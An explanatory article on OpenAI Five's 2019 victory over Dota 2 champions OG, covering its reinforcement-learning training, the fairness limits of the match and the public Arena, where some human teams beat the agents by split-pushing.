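# OpenAI Five's 2019 win over Dota 2 champions OG and the public Arena that followed

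## Dota 2 and how OpenAI Five learned to play it

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five game-playing agents from the AI company OpenAI, beat OG, the reigning world champions of the video game Dota 2, by two games to none. The match took place in San Francisco (Vanian, *Why Video Games Are Key to Better A.I.*, 2019). From 18 to 21 April OpenAI let the public play against the agents online, and the agents won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Twenty-nine teams beat them, some more than once.

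OpenAI trained the agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. Most of the technical detail below comes from the fullest account of the project, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021).

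### The game

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five play on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and the team that destroys the other side's ancient wins. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and towers guard each lane. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, walk down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet.

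Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes and by destroying buildings. Gold buys items, experience improves abilities, and a hero who could barely kill one creep at the start can often kill a whole group at once by the end. A hero who dies returns after a delay. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and "fog of war" hides the rest. Before play begins, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a phase called the draft. The game had 117 heroes in 2019, and OpenAI Five supported 17 of them.

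Dota 2 is hard for reinforcement learning partly because its games are long. A game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions a game. Berner and colleagues give 80 moves for a typical game of chess and 150 for Go. With so many decisions, it is hard to tell which ones led to a win. The fog also makes learning harder, because good play depends on guessing what opponents are doing out of sight.

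The agent also had many actions to choose from. At each step it picked a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and then chose which of up to 189 units to target, which point on a nine-by-nine grid to use, and how many frames to wait. These choices multiply to as many as 1,837,080 combinations, most of them meaningless at any given moment. Berner and colleagues therefore counted the actions available in the two games against OG and found averages of 8,000 to 80,000 per step, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go.

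OpenAI had expected a game like Dota 2 to require new ideas, in particular hierarchical RL, which breaks a long task into shorter ones. Instead, it used an existing learning algorithm and reported in its announcement of the win that the improvement it needed was scale (OpenAI, 2019).

### The agent

Five copies of a single neural network each controlled one of the team's five heroes. The network had about 159 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 84% of them in a single "long short-term memory" (LSTM) layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM carries an internal state from each step to the next, so the agent can act on things it observed earlier but can no longer see. The copies had identical parameters, but each kept its own memory and received an extra input identifying its hero. In an early description, OpenAI (2018) stressed that the design had no explicit communication channel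 between heroes. The final version included a small step that pooled part of the processed observations across the team, though the five copies already received nearly the same observations.

At every step, the network received about 16,000 values through the game's programming interface instead of reading the screen. These included the position, health and attack speed of each visible unit, the state of each hero's items and abilities, and a coarse map of the surroundings. When an enemy hero went into the fog, the system repeated the last values observed. OpenAI said it used the interface because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times as much computing power.

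The interface kept the fog of war but gave the agents all visible information at once, while a human has to move the camera and click through menus to see it. It also left out some things that humans can see. For a time in 2018, the inputs omitted the zones where one hero's shrapnel rains down. The agents learned to walk out of such a zone because their health was falling, but they did not learn to avoid walking in.

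Hand-written rules, not the learned policy, handled several parts of play:

- the order in which each hero improved its abilities
- which items to buy, and in what order
- which items to keep ready for use and which to store in the backpack
- the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

Most of these scripted decisions were left over from early in the project, when the policy controlled only a few actions and scripts did everything else. Berner and colleagues think the agent could have played better if it had learned to make these decisions itself, but they saw no need to replace the remaining scripts once it was beating the best humans.

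The agents trained on randomly chosen heroes and never learned to draft, so OpenAI handled the draft separately. The network had an additional output that estimated the probability of winning, and at the start of a game this estimate depends almost entirely on the line-ups. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, and OpenAI computed the estimate for all of them in advance. At each turn of the draft, a conventional search program used these estimates to choose the hero that gave its side the best chance of winning against the strongest possible replies.

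### The training loop

Training ran in a continuous cycle across thousands of machines. Ordinary processors ran the games at about half normal speed. At each step they sent observations to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs), which ran the network and returned an action for each hero, chosen at random according to the policy's probabilities. After 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, a record of the play went to another pool of GPUs, the optimizers, which calculated adjustments to the network's parameters. After every 32 adjustments, the optimizers published a new version of the network, which the games in progress then used.

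The adjustment used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Along with choosing an action, the network estimates how much reward lies ahead. The difference between the reward that followed and this estimate is the action's "advantage", which is positive if the action turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and OpenAI lengthened the time horizon of this discounting from 60 seconds to 840 over the course of the run.

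A large update based on one batch of games can ruin a policy that was working, so PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Suppose the policy that played the games gave "attack" a probability of 10% in some situation, and attacking went better than expected. With OpenAI Five's setting of 0.2, the update gains nothing from this example by raising the probability above 12%. If attacking had gone worse than expected, it would gain nothing by lowering the probability below 8%. The limit does not apply when a probability has moved in the wrong direction, so mistakes can still be corrected in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 stands for random behaviour and 1 for the best result on each task, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any. PPO is now used well beyond games, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language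 Models* (2026) takes it as background for work on language models.

### Reward and team spirit

An AI learns slowly if its only feedback is whether it won a 45-minute game. OpenAI therefore used a "shaped" reward, which also gave points for things that experienced players consider good. Every hero on the winning team received 5 points. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks, the buildings in its base where its creeps appear, earned the whole team 6 points. Taken at face value, these weights made 1,000 gold worth more to a hero than winning the game. Team members set the weights at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2 and changed them little afterwards.

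The system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both profit from the same situation. Because heroes earn far more reward late in a game, it also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, which left about a fifth of the original value after half an hour.

The shaping sped up learning but was not strictly necessary. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the final result, and the agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though they needed much more play.

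There remained the problem of teamwork. If each hero collects only its own reward, it has little reason to help the others. If all rewards are shared, a hero's reward depends mostly on what its four teammates did, and it becomes hard to learn which of its own actions were any good. OpenAI's solution was a number between 0 and 1, "team spirit", written τ. If ρ_i is what hero i earned by itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the reward that hero i finally receives is

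r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

If one hero earns 2 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.4. With a team spirit (τ) of 0, the first hero keeps its 2 points. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.52, and each teammate receives 0.12. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.4. The total is 2 points in every case. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. During the main run, OpenAI raised the value from 0.3 to 1, so the heroes learned first to fight individually and then to play for the team.

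### Self-play and randomisation

The agent played all these games against other copies of itself, a method called self-play, in which the opponents improve at the same rate as the learner. The network started from random parameters, and according to OpenAI, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map in the first games. Within hours they were collecting gold and contesting the lanes, and within days they had adopted basic human strategies.

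Self-play also has a well-known weakness. An agent that only plays its latest self needs only the narrow set of tactics that beats that opponent, and it may forget how to deal with anything else. In a game where strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it could cycle through them indefinitely without getting stronger. OpenAI called this "strategy collapse". To prevent it, the current version played itself in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%. Each past version had a score that determined how often it was chosen. The score fell whenever the current agent beat that version, so old versions that could still win remained in use as opponents.

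Still, all of these opponents came from a single line of training, so they would not include a strategy that no version had ever tried. OpenAI used randomisation to widen the range of strategies, having learned its value from an earlier agent that played one-on-one Dota 2. In March 2017 that agent could defeat scripted bots, but it began to beat humans only after the developers randomised properties such as health and speed during training. Later a test player found a way to beat it consistently, but started to lose after the developers increased the randomisation.

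OpenAI Five inherited this approach. For each training game, the system picked both teams at random from the pool of heroes and varied the heroes' starting level, gold, armour, speed and other attributes. It also altered the scripted item purchases by deleting some items and inserting others, which it drew from records of what humans usually buy for each hero. The system used no other data from human games. It also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable prize, from none to full, because early agents always lost to Roshan at full strength and learned never to go near it.

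At one stage the agents had settled into moving as a group of five in a single lane, so OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later test with and without these assignments showed little benefit.

### Surgery

The training run that produced OpenAI Five began on 30 June 2018 and lasted ten months. During that time, Valve updated Dota 2 about every two weeks, sometimes with new items, new abilities and a revised map, and the agent had to play the current version to face professionals. The developers were also changing the agent itself, adding inputs, actions and capacity. An altered network normally has to be trained again from scratch, so OpenAI developed a set of techniques, which it called surgery, for fitting a trained network to a changed game or design without losing its skill. It used surgery more than twenty times.

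The simplest case is a new input. In October 2018 the developers added timers showing when certain creeps and bonuses would next appear. They connected these to the network with weights of zero, because random weights would have added noise to everything it had learned. A layer that computed Wx from its old inputs x now computes Wx + 0·x′, where x′ is the new inputs, so its output stays the same. Training then moves the zeros to useful values if the new information helps. An ordinary layer can be enlarged in a similar way, by giving the added units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that they don't affect the rest of the network at first.

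This method did not work for the memory layer, because its output feeds back into itself. If the new weights had been zeros, the new units would have been identical and stayed that way throughout training, while ordinary random weights would have damaged play. When OpenAI doubled the layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, it used random weights small enough not to lower the agent's measured skill. OpenAI gave the agent control of new actions gradually, raising the share of training games in which it had control from none to all. It adopted this approach after trying a single-step handover of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a hero immediately. The agent used buyback badly at first, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which everyone used it badly.

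Deciding which weights to keep took a lot of manual work. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated the decision by tracing which inputs interact with which weights and comparing the old network with the new. They tested this on the network that had played OG, adding 12 new inputs per hero, and could carry over 98.68% of the parameters. They also estimated that retraining from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. This probably overstates the time saved because, as Berner and colleagues concede, a team that had to start over each time would have made fewer changes.

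In an April 2019 Reddit Q&A hosted by the OpenAI developer nadipity, a team member described surgeries that had failed silently, after which the agents suddenly behaved very strangely. Training was particularly unstable in the final weeks before the match with OG. OpenAI moved the agent to Dota 2 version 7.21 eight days before the match, and around the same time training runs were slowly going wrong for reasons the team could not identify. The team went back to an earlier saved version and dropped several recent additions, including a learned replacement for the item-swapping script that had done no better than the script. The agents that played OG therefore still used hand-written rules for swapping items.

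## The match against OG and the limits on it

### The record against strong teams

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost four games in a row to professional players. The first two were the last games of a private series against Team Secret. The other two were at The International, the annual world championship of Dota 2, where it lost to paiN Gaming, which OpenAI placed among the top 18 teams in the world, and to a group of Chinese stars. From October it won all twelve games that Berner and colleagues record against professional teams, including the two against OG.

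| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Length of wins | Length of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 |
| 9 Aug 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17:00 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22 Aug 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | – | 52:29 |
| 23 Aug 2018 | Chinese all-star team | 0–1 | – | 45:44 |
| 5 Oct 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | – |
| 16 Jan 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24:29, 25:08, 27:36, 25:30 | – |
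| 1 Feb 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | – |
| 13 Apr 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38:18, 20:51 | – |

All five defeats lasted more than 35 minutes, while the three wins from the same month took less than 25. Berner and colleagues explain that the early agents preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. The agents won quickly if the first fights went well, but they had no way to recover once they fell behind. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), they kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games at The International. The loss on 5 August was also partly due to the audience, who chose the agents' heroes for that game and deliberately picked a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agents estimated their chance of winning at 2.9% before play began.

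With more training, the agents learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind. Two of the wins over Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes, so by October the agents could win long games.

Accounts from 2019 often count eight wins over professional teams instead of twelve. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a blog post after the match that OpenAI had announced each of the three private series as 2–0. The count of twelve includes games without a normal draft, such as two against SG Esports in which both sides used the same heroes.

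### The two games

The match with OG was a best of three, streamed live. Before OG chose its first hero, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning was 52.8%. It rose to 65.1% after OG picked Earthshaker. The agents had never learned to handle the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, so teams with this hero did worse in training. The jump therefore reflected how copies of OpenAI Five played Earthshaker and was weak evidence about how OG would play it. OG picked the hero again in the second game.

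In the first game, OG planned to exploit the agents' supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play, according to Win.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen took Riki, an unusual choice for the middle lane, and Sébastien Debs used Viper to cut off waves of creeps. About five minutes in, OG killed three of the agents' heroes in quick succession, and the agents' estimated chance of winning dropped.

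The agents also paid to revive dead heroes early in the game, when human teams usually save their gold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, tweeted that this was common in test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". Player.One (2019) credited the buybacks with turning the game around, but The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported that OG still led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. Irpan could not tell whether early buybacks were a good idea or just a quirk of an agent that won anyway.

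At about that point OG killed the agents' Sven, destroyed a tower and asked in the game's chat for a new estimate. Less than a minute later the agents had killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and an estimate above 95% appeared. The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019) reported that this baffled the commentators, who thought the game was even. Within two minutes the agents had broken through the middle lane and destroyed both barracks there, though OG held out until 38:18.

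Berner and colleagues later replayed the game to successive versions of Rerun, a second agent they trained from scratch after the match. Rerun's estimates converged on those of the original agent. This suggests the 95% estimate wasn't peculiar to one training run, but both agents had learned from self-play and could have shared a bias. One game is also too little evidence to distinguish a 95% chance from, say, a 75% chance.

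The agents shared gold more evenly than OG did. According to The Game Haus, the gap in wealth between the richest and poorest hero at the end of the first game was about 7,000 gold for OpenAI Five and more than 18,000 for OG. Human support players often leave kills to the team's strongest hero, who can make the most of the gold, but the agents took kills as fast as they could. They also kept badly wounded heroes in fights. In one fight, their Crystal Maiden was surrounded by enemies with less than a tenth of her health left, but she used her most powerful ability and helped her team kill three heroes while losing one.

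For the second game OG chose a more conventional line-up, and the agents' estimated chance of winning after the draft was about 60%, down from 70% in the first game. OG lost its first towers within about ten minutes and its first barracks at 17 minutes, and OpenAI Five won at 20:51. "I thought we had game one for sure," OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said afterwards, but he admitted that the second had been rough.

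OpenAI then held a cooperative game with two humans and three agents on each side. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, and OpenAI was surprised that they could play with humans at all. The presenter Jorien "Sheever" van der Heijden, who played in the game, said that her Viper had given his life for her. The game had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the agents were better teammates than humans would have been.

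### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI called OpenAI Five "the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game" and said no AI had previously beaten esports professionals on a livestream. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, had beaten professionals in private but lost its live match. Berner and colleagues went further, writing that the win showed self-play could achieve "superhuman performance on a difficult task".

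The first claim is about an event, and it holds as long as readers know the rules of the match. The claim of superhuman performance is harder to settle. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue that no contest between a human and a machine can be completely fair, because the two differ in what they perceive, how they act, how much they have practised and what else they know about the world. They think such contests are still worth holding but that winning one cannot establish human-level intelligence, and OpenAI did not claim that it could. The question here is whether any of these differences could have decided the match.

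### Heroes and items

Both teams chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and neither could use items that give a player temporary control of extra units. Berner and colleagues say they left these items out to avoid technical complexity. At the match, the developers told the audience that the rule protected the humans, because the agents could direct many units at once without delay. The agents could well have gained that advantage with training, but OpenAI had not trained them to use such units.

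The small hero pool also removed some strategies that humans would normally use. In a Reddit discussion started by the pseudonymous writer gwern, one commenter noted that the usual answer to a team that attacks in a group is split-pushing, which means attacking undefended buildings in different parts of the map while avoiding large fights. The heroes best suited to this were not in the pool. Another commenter called the result "a somewhat hollow victory" and doubted that current methods could handle the full game. gwern replied that the same doubts had seemed just as justified when the agents could play only one against one. That is a good reason not to rule out the full game, but it does not show that the agents of April 2019 could play it. Irpan regretted the limit because the agents could not discover new uses for heroes they had never played.

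OpenAI's own evidence on larger hero pools is mixed. In a small test, Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch with different numbers of heroes and compared their early progress. Agents trained with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of agents trained with 17. Berner and colleagues estimated from this that a full-scale agent with 80 heroes would need about 20% more training (strictly, 0.8 times the speed means 25% more), but warned that the slowdown might grow later in training. Every evaluation game also used the same five heroes, so the test measured how much the extra heroes slowed the agents' progress with those five, not how well they played the other 75.

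After The International, OpenAI tried to expand the main agent's hero pool, training for several weeks with up to 25 heroes. The new heroes reached a rating of about 5,000, better than roughly 95% of Dota 2 players but well below professional level, and they were not improving fast enough to be ready for OG. OpenAI had not had time to find out why. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool needed better matchmaking in training, or that new heroes needed longer to catch up with the old ones.

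Later work at the Chinese company Tencent suggests that the order of training matters. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye and colleagues (2020) built an agent for Honor of Kings, a game of the same type as Dota 2, with a pool of 40 heroes. A pool of 17 heroes allows 4.9 million possible line-ups, while a pool of 40 allows about 214 billion. They divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate "teacher" network on a fixed match-up within each group. They then trained one network to imitate all four teachers, and only afterward had it play with random line-ups from the whole pool, whereas OpenAI had started with random line-ups.

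This took 336 hours. When Ye and colleagues used random line-ups from the start, the agent was still 400 rating points short of the target after 480 hours, a gap at which the stronger side wins about ten games in eleven. With only 20 heroes, both methods worked, in 144 and 192 hours. OpenAI might have done better with random line-ups than this comparison implies, since its network was about nine times as large. Still, the result shows that a pool of 40 heroes was feasible. Tencent's agent won 40 of 42 games against professionals in early 2020, with no restrictions on items.

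Honor of Kings had 101 heroes at the time, so the 40-hero system also covered only part of its game. Five years later, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still cited that system as the advance on OpenAI Five's 17 heroes.

### Game data and reaction time

Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article that called OpenAI Five's direct access to game data "basically cheating" and compared the agents to a team with programmable mice and telepathy. The fog of war did apply to the agents, contrary to The Register's claim that OpenAI Five could see the whole map. Having all the visible information at once probably helped them in close fights. Win.gg noted that their heroes often survived these fights with very little health.

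Berner and colleagues did not think the difference biased the comparison much, but they did not measure its effect. AlphaStar's results hint that it can matter. AlphaStar beat professionals in private matches while it could observe every visible part of the map at once. After DeepMind made it move a camera as a human does, it lost a live game to a player it had beaten before. That was a single game with a changed agent, so the camera may not have been the reason.

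Canaan and colleagues defend the use of game data on other grounds. They argue that if every game-playing agent had to work from the screen, research on strategy would have to wait for advances in computer vision. Using the screen would not make the contest equal either, since a computer could still judge distances between objects far more accurately than a human. This is a good defence of the research, but it leaves open how much of OpenAI Five's advantage over OG came from better strategy.

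Reaction time is easier to compare. The agents observed the game every fourth frame, and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed an action. They therefore took five to eight frames to react to new information, depending on when it arrived. That is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues put typical human reaction time at 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests and expect it to be longer in a real game of Dota 2. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an average of 230 milliseconds for professionals in another game, Blade & Soul.

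On average, the agents were only slightly faster than good human players. But their reaction delay did not grow in crowded fights, and all five heroes acted on nearly the same information. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, thought the 2018 agents interrupted spells and combined abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans, despite a nominal 200-millisecond delay. Irpan found the play against OG more believable, like that of a human with very good mechanical skill.

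Elon Musk has since proposed a match that would address both complaints. He challenged T1, six-time League of Legends world champions, to play xAI's Grok 5 in 2026. The model would work from the screen, with human-like limits on its reactions. T1 accepted, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*.

### The opponent and the number of games

OG were the reigning champions, having won The International in August 2018, but by April 2019 they were no longer clearly the best team. Irpan found them ranked about 11th by tournament results. He did not think this mattered much, because earlier game-playing agents had needed only more training to get from semi-professional to professional level, and OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams too. This is plausible, but nobody tested it against the top of the ranking. Team Secret, one of the teams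 Irpan considered stronger than OG, had beaten the agents in August 2018, and Berner and colleagues list no rematch.

OG also had little reason to practise. A commenter in the Reddit discussion argued that professionals would have to learn the 17-hero game almost as a new game, and had real tournaments with prize money to prepare for. The commenter also thought OG had not taken the match seriously and had played worse than at their last major tournament. *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG* (Rondina, 2019) reported the match on 27 March, so the team had at least 17 days' notice. The agents had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, always with a small pool of heroes, though only the last eight days of training used the version of the game played in the match.

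OG could watch the agents' public games from 2018, whereas Garry Kasparov complained after losing to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 that he should have had access to its earlier games. But OG's plan for the first game drew on what people believed about the 2018 agents, and the agents had improved a great deal by the time of the match.

Finally, two games are too few to show that the agents were stronger than OG. If their true chance of winning a game is p, their chance of winning n games in a row is pⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval. For two wins out of two, the lower end is 16%, which is below 50%, so OG could still have been the stronger team. Ye and colleagues calculate 63% for the eight wins that OpenAI first announced, and the same method gives 74% for all twelve. These figures treat four different teams as one opponent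 and ignore changes to the agents between October and April. Tencent's 40 wins in 42 games give a narrower range of 84% to 99%, and its professional opponents had ten weeks to try different strategies.

The longer record makes it unlikely that OpenAI Five's win was a fluke, but it gives little evidence of what a team could do after many games against the same agents. N0tail predicted that OG would start winning in a longer series. Berner and colleagues themselves wrote that beating the champions once did not prove a broad understanding of the game. Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the Arena to see whether creative opponents could beat the agents consistently.

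## The public Arena and the teams that kept winning

### Tricks that beat the 2017 bot

OpenAI already knew that a crowd could find weaknesses that professionals had missed. In August 2017, its earlier one-on-one Dota 2 bot beat the top professional Sumail 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. At The International that month, OpenAI let players try to beat the bot any way they liked. They played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of trick that worked.

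Some players lured the bot's creeps away by approaching each new group as it appeared between two of the bot's towers. Dozens of creeps could end up chasing the player instead of walking down the lane, while the player's own creeps slowly wore down the undefended tower. Others bought two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, and used the large speed advantage they gave at the start to kill the bot early. They then had to turn that lead into a second kill. A few very good players killed the bot in the opening minutes by hitting it with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in quick succession, which OpenAI noted took a lot of skill.

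OpenAI knew how to fix such problems one at a time. When the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training games. Stronger randomisation in training had ended one test player's run of wins. But in both cases somebody had to find the weakness first. For the five-player game, OpenAI wrote, it would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". The Arena tested whether OpenAI Five was such a system. OpenAI said in its announcement that it did not know how far the new agents shared the old bot's vulnerability to clever strategies.

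### Predictions and rules

After the match, OG's N0tail was asked how his team would do in a longer series. He said they would certainly take one game out of five, would win more if they played ten, and after fifty would be winning "very very reliably". He also thought the agents had exploitable flaws in how they dealt with vision, meaning what each team can see.

Irpan, who quoted these remarks, expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, players' slang for a crude trick that an opponent can't handle. He argued that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. But he allowed that the agents might be too strong for everyone, as a version of the Go program AlphaGo had been when it won 60 out of 60 games against professionals. gwern suggested that if the whole Dota 2 community, sharing what it learned, could neither drag the agents into long games nor cheese them, it would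 be safe to conclude that the agents were very good.

The Arena was open for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on 18 April to midnight on 21 April. Anyone who registered could play a competitive game, with five humans against OpenAI Five, or a cooperative game, with the agents as teammates. The limits on heroes and items still applied.

The agents did not learn from these games. In a Reddit session hosted by nadipity during the Arena, a developer said that OpenAI had exported a fixed copy of the network a few days earlier. Training continued elsewhere, but the team did not expect to swap in a newer copy because the gain would be too small to justify the technical risk. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* also reports that every team faced the same version.

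A strategy that worked on Friday would therefore still work on Sunday, and players knew it. Sputnik's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) quoted the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström as writing, "The bots are locked." Players collected the agents' weaknesses on Reddit and the chat service Discord. This gave them an advantage they would not have had against a human team, which would have changed its play after losing. It also made the Arena a much better test of a single policy than a two-game match could be.

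### The results

OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games, an average of 2.3 games per team. According to Berner and colleagues, it won 7,215 and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, sometimes right after the draft. Berner and colleagues counted all of these as wins for the agents, though they note that a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. This figure probably understates the agents' strength a little, since people mostly gave up when they were losing. Teams that played to the end won about one game in 98, compared with one in 173 if the abandoned games count.

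Some press reports applied the 99.4% figure to the wrong total. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* paired it with 42,729 games, but about 35,500 of those were cooperative. The article also gave the number of wins as 4,075, which excludes abandoned games and corresponds to a 99.0% win rate. Its headline, like one passage by Berner and colleagues, treats 99.4% as a share of players, but it is a share of games. The share of teams that never won was 99.1%.

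OpenAI Five first lost after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the Arena. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat it in about 45 minutes, with 34 kills to its 24. ONE Esports mentions allegations that the human side cheated but gives no details. Excluding this game would reduce OpenAI Five's losses to 41 and would not affect the evidence from teams that won repeatedly.

Three teams beat the agents in the first 1,000 games. By 20 April, when Sputnik published its story, nine teams had won and the agents' record stood at 1,923–9. Greg Brockman told Motherboard, in remarks Sputnik relayed, that nobody had yet beaten the agents twice in a row. The agents lost 33 of the remaining 5,325 games. Their loss rate rose only slightly, from about 0.5% to 0.6%, but a few teams began to win repeatedly.

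The most successful team, led by a player called "ainodehna", won ten games. Player.One and ONE Esports describe this as a ten-game streak, while Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports only that one team won ten. None of the three sources gives the total number of games the team played, so its overall win rate is unknown. Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row.

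These streaks do not fit the count of 29 winning teams. If one team won ten games, the other 28 shared 32 wins, and at most two of them could have won three. Player.One gives 22 winning teams, which would fit the streaks. Perhaps Berner and colleagues reached 29 by counting a team again when it changed a player. GamesBeat reports that 115 different people won a competitive game, which is close to the 110 players in 22 teams and well below the 145 in 29 separate teams. The three-game streaks are therefore a little uncertain, but every account that mentions the ten wins credits them to a single team.

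### How split-pushing beat the agents

According to Brockman, the winning teams' strategy was to take advantage of every weakness they could find, gradually build up resources and "never engage Five in a fair fight". ONE Esports describes the approach of the team that won ten games as split-pushing, helped by a few gaps in the agents' play.

OpenAI Five was most dangerous when its heroes gathered, won a large fight and destroyed buildings while the enemy heroes were dead. Split-pushing avoids that fight. If the five agents advance together down the middle lane, a human player can go to a side lane, kill the creeps there and attack a tower alongside the human team's own creeps. If the agents all keep going, they lose the tower. If they send heroes back to defend it, their attack in the middle weakens, and the human can leave before they arrive and appear in another lane.

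Ignoring the human would still be the right choice if five heroes could destroy buildings faster than one. The ten-win team kept the agents from doing so by "cutting" creeps, or killing the agents' creeps before they reached the human base. Dota 2 has a rule called backdoor protection that makes buildings much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so even all five agents together could make little progress in the base.

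Meanwhile, the humans kept attacking towers. They used invisibility to reach buildings, attack them and escape the heroes who came to kill them, and they bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the agents' ancient was exposed, the humans could destroy it quickly because the agents were slow to return to defend it.

The agents had lost long games in 2018 because of the same weakness. Training had since reduced it, but they still relied heavily on large battles, and self-play had given them little experience of opponents who avoided fights for an entire game. Some of the human wins were very long. Player.One reports lengths of 26 to 71 minutes, apparently for the games humans won, since the agents had beaten OG in less than 21.

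In the session nadipity hosted, one of OpenAI's developers disagreed with the common view that the agents knew only how to attack as a group of five. The developer said that their strategies were far more varied and that they underrated the group attack against humans, because in training they used it only against copies of themselves that defended well. If so, the agents struggled more because they responded badly when the other team spread out than because they attacked together too often. The descriptions of the ten-win games fit this explanation, particularly the agents' failure to return to the ancient.

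Invisibility is a less clear case. Players normally reveal invisible heroes with special items, such as sentry wards, but a script decided when OpenAI's agents bought wards. The agents chose where to put them, and sometimes placed four in the same spot. The developers guessed that they did this to free up space for better items. One developer listed warding among the things that had turned out much worse than expected. Brockman tweeted that scripted components were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he counted invisibility among the things the agents could still learn. It is therefore hard to say how much of the human success came from faults in the learned policy and how much from the rules around it.

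The human players succeeded with split-pushing even without the heroes best suited to it, which suggests that the small hero pool had protected the agents from stronger versions of the strategy.

Dota 2's map is not symmetrical, which may have helped the humans a little. Of their 42 wins, 27 came on the side called Radiant and 15 on the other side, Dire. When OpenAI Five played itself with the same heroes on both sides, Radiant won 55–56% of the time.

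### Luck, skill or a weakness

Teams beat the agents in 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58%. If every team had this chance in every game, the probability of winning three given games in a row would be 0.0058³, or about 2 in 10 million. Even if every game in the Arena could have started a streak, the expected number of three-game streaks would be only about 0.0014, or about 0.004 if abandoned games are left out. A single three-game streak would therefore have been very surprising, and luck can't plausibly explain a ten-game streak.

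But this calculation rules out only the idea that all teams had the same chance of winning. A professional team might have a 30% chance in any game because its players are very good at Dota 2. It would then win three in a row about once in 37 attempts, without having discovered anything about OpenAI Five in particular.

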